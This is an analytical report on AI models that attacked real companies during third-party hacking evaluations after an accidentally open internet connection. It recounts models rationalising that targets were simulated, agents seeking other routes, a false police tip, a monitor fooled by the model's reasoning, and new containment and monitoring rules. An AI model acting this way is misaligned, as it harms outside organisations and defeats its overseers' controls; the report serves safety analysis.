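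A borrowed company name could explain the Opus 4.7 attacks and at least one of Google's cases, but not the malicious package or the attack on an unrelated company. Anthropic states that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. All of these incidents involved the open connection, and Irregular writes that most of the problems it found came from internet access controls. So there was probably one general fault, the open connection, and a second that directed some of the models to the same victim. Meta has published too little to show whether the second fault also affected its test.

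The companies describe the general fault slightly differently. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic described a misunderstanding with the contractor and said that neither had known the connection was open. Irregular now plans to document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers, which suggests that the mistake may have arisen between the companies.

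Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists OpenAI among the companies whose models compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack got out through flaws in OpenAI's own package service, so the open connection doesn't explain that attack.

### One false assumption behind several layers

Anthropic had two protections against an attack on a real company. The network was supposed to keep Claude inside the exercise, and Claude's training was supposed to stop it from harming real organisations. But the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access and didn't say which systems were off limits. The connection was in fact open, so the network didn't contain Claude, and the prompt had given it a reason to treat any machine it found as fictional.

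Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of test environments have an open connection by mistake, and that a model attacks systems it knows are real 1% of the time. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% chance of an attack. But if the same model attacks 60% of the time after being told that everything is simulated, the true chance is 0.6%, or 60 times as high.

In July, Anthropic thought the false statement explained most of what Claude had done. It revised this view in September, after re-running the models from various points in the incidents with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

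The other two models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 had recognised its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model may have stopped only by chance, since it carried on in most of the re-runs.

An accurate prompt would therefore have helped, but probably not enough. In a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet, and the model still took unauthorised actions there.

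The false assumption could also spread to a monitor. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on the records of the three main incidents, and those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. Checking network logs would make this monitor less dependent on the agent's account, as checking separate records would for the payment monitors.

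### Four laboratories and one supplier

Laboratories that train their models separately can still all have the same accident if they share a testing contractor. Suppose that four laboratories each use their own contractor, and that each contractor has an independent 2% chance of leaving a connection open in a given year. All four laboratories would be exposed in the same year about once in six million years. If they shared one contractor with the same 2% chance, this would happen about once in 50 years.

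Sharing a contractor leaves the average number of exposed laboratories the same and lowers the chance that at least one is exposed from almost 8% to 2%. A good contractor may also make fewer mistakes than four inexperienced ones. But when laboratories rely on the same supplier's set-up, people can't count on one to notice what another has missed, or treat a test that runs smoothly at three of them as three independent checks of the network.

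A shared supplier can also spread a correction quickly. Irregular told all the affected laboratories about the problem in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Outsiders learned of it later, and Google said it hadn't needed to announce its incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended. That description is too favorable. The network boundary had failed and Gemini had already entered three companies' systems when it stopped, so the last layer of protection only limited the damage.

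### How the companies found the failures

| Company | Date of the break-ins | How the case came to light | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April or later | Anthropic searched old test records on 23 and 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic collected records for an outside review in August | 9 September |
| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 5 August, after a press report |
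| Google | May | Irregular says it notified the laboratories in late July | 18 September, after a press report |

Anthropic started searching two days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, and identified the first three cases within about a day. So the evidence was fairly easy to find once someone looked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that before the search, the company had monitored some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of test records, after the runs had finished.

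The affected organisations were not a reliable backup for detection. Anthropic was initially able to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed the activity.

Monitoring was also difficult because the models were supposed to be hacking. Irregular points out that ordinary security tools flag most of the legitimate work in these tests. The attacks on real systems usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps. The contractor also typically had only 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests. As in OpenAI's test, the monitor needed information about which targets were permitted.

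#### Six runs in 141,006

Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in six runs, or about one run in 23,500. Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

Irregular usually runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. Even if the rate stayed at one in 23,500, a set of 5,000 independent runs would have about a one-in-five chance of including an attack on a real system. The runs aren't actually independent, since four of the six incidents involved the same exercise and the same victim.

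The rate is also a poor guide to future runs because it combines the chance that the connection is open with the chance that a model uses it to attack someone. Suppose that only 600 of the 141,006 runs had an open connection. The six attacks would then mean that 1% of the exposed runs ended in an attack. If a new mistake opened the connection in every run, the same models would attack real systems about 1,400 times. More capable or more persistent models could also raise the chance that an open connection leads to an attack.

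The count also depends on how thorough the search was. An AI agent helped select the records for the first search, and it missed a set of runs that also had internet access, including the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

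That is good evidence against a large number of similar incidents. It is weaker evidence that none remain, because more than 98% of the records never reached the second stage. Finding all four known cases is also a small test, and Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like. A search that missed half of such cases would still have a 6% chance of finding all four.

### Changes to the tests

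By the end of August, Anthropic had concluded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It paused external security tests of unreleased models while it added more layers. One is a classifier that blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person if a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access.

Anthropic also asked outside testers to follow new rules. By default, the only outside connection should be to the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Testers should first have the model try to escape under close human supervision, without internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox. A separate monitor, given the scope of the exercise, should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic.

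Some other rules deal with the reasons a model might leave the exercise. Testers should confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent that can't reach its assigned target often looks for another way to finish. That happened in at least two of Anthropic's incidents. Prompts should also tell the model not to use the internet, instead of telling it that there is no internet, because the instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network.

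Irregular disabled the faulty scenario, expanded its manual reviews and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also recognised that it needed to recheck fictional company names before each run, because people register new web addresses all the time.

In October, Anthropic reportedly went further and cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* says the restriction will last until the company can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It also says Anthropic dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline.

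The decision followed the discovery of less serious cases outside the security tests. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police, who marked it as spam. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that this happened on 18 July and that Anthropic found it on 28 September. The Tribune adds that Anthropic's updated tools blocked all of the reported cases in the company's tests, though the company already knew about these cases.

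### Removing the connection or guarding it

If a test has no internet connection, its safety doesn't depend on what a model concludes about its surroundings or on a monitor judging each action correctly. Testers can also confirm before a run that the connection is closed. But an attempt to remove the connection can fail through the same kind of mistake that caused these incidents. OpenAI's September escape happened after the company had moved its models offline.

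A closed network still needs monitoring, but the monitoring is easier. Any connection to a public website is a reason to stop a test that needs no outside traffic. When a test allows internet access, the monitor has to identify which of thousands of connections are acceptable.

Testing models offline is less realistic. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. A model that performs poorly offline might be much more dangerous after release, so an unrealistic test could lead a company to choose safeguards that are too weak. Saved web pages and simulated services can partly replace the internet, but they can't include everything an attacker might find there.

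That drawback doesn't justify the open connection in Anthropic's tests, because the company had intended to run them without internet access. Other tests may have a better case for live access, particularly those that measure how well a model researches a target online. For those, testers could allow connections only to systems whose owners have agreed to take part. These tests would be somewhat less realistic, but a monitor could block every other address without having to work out what the model intended.
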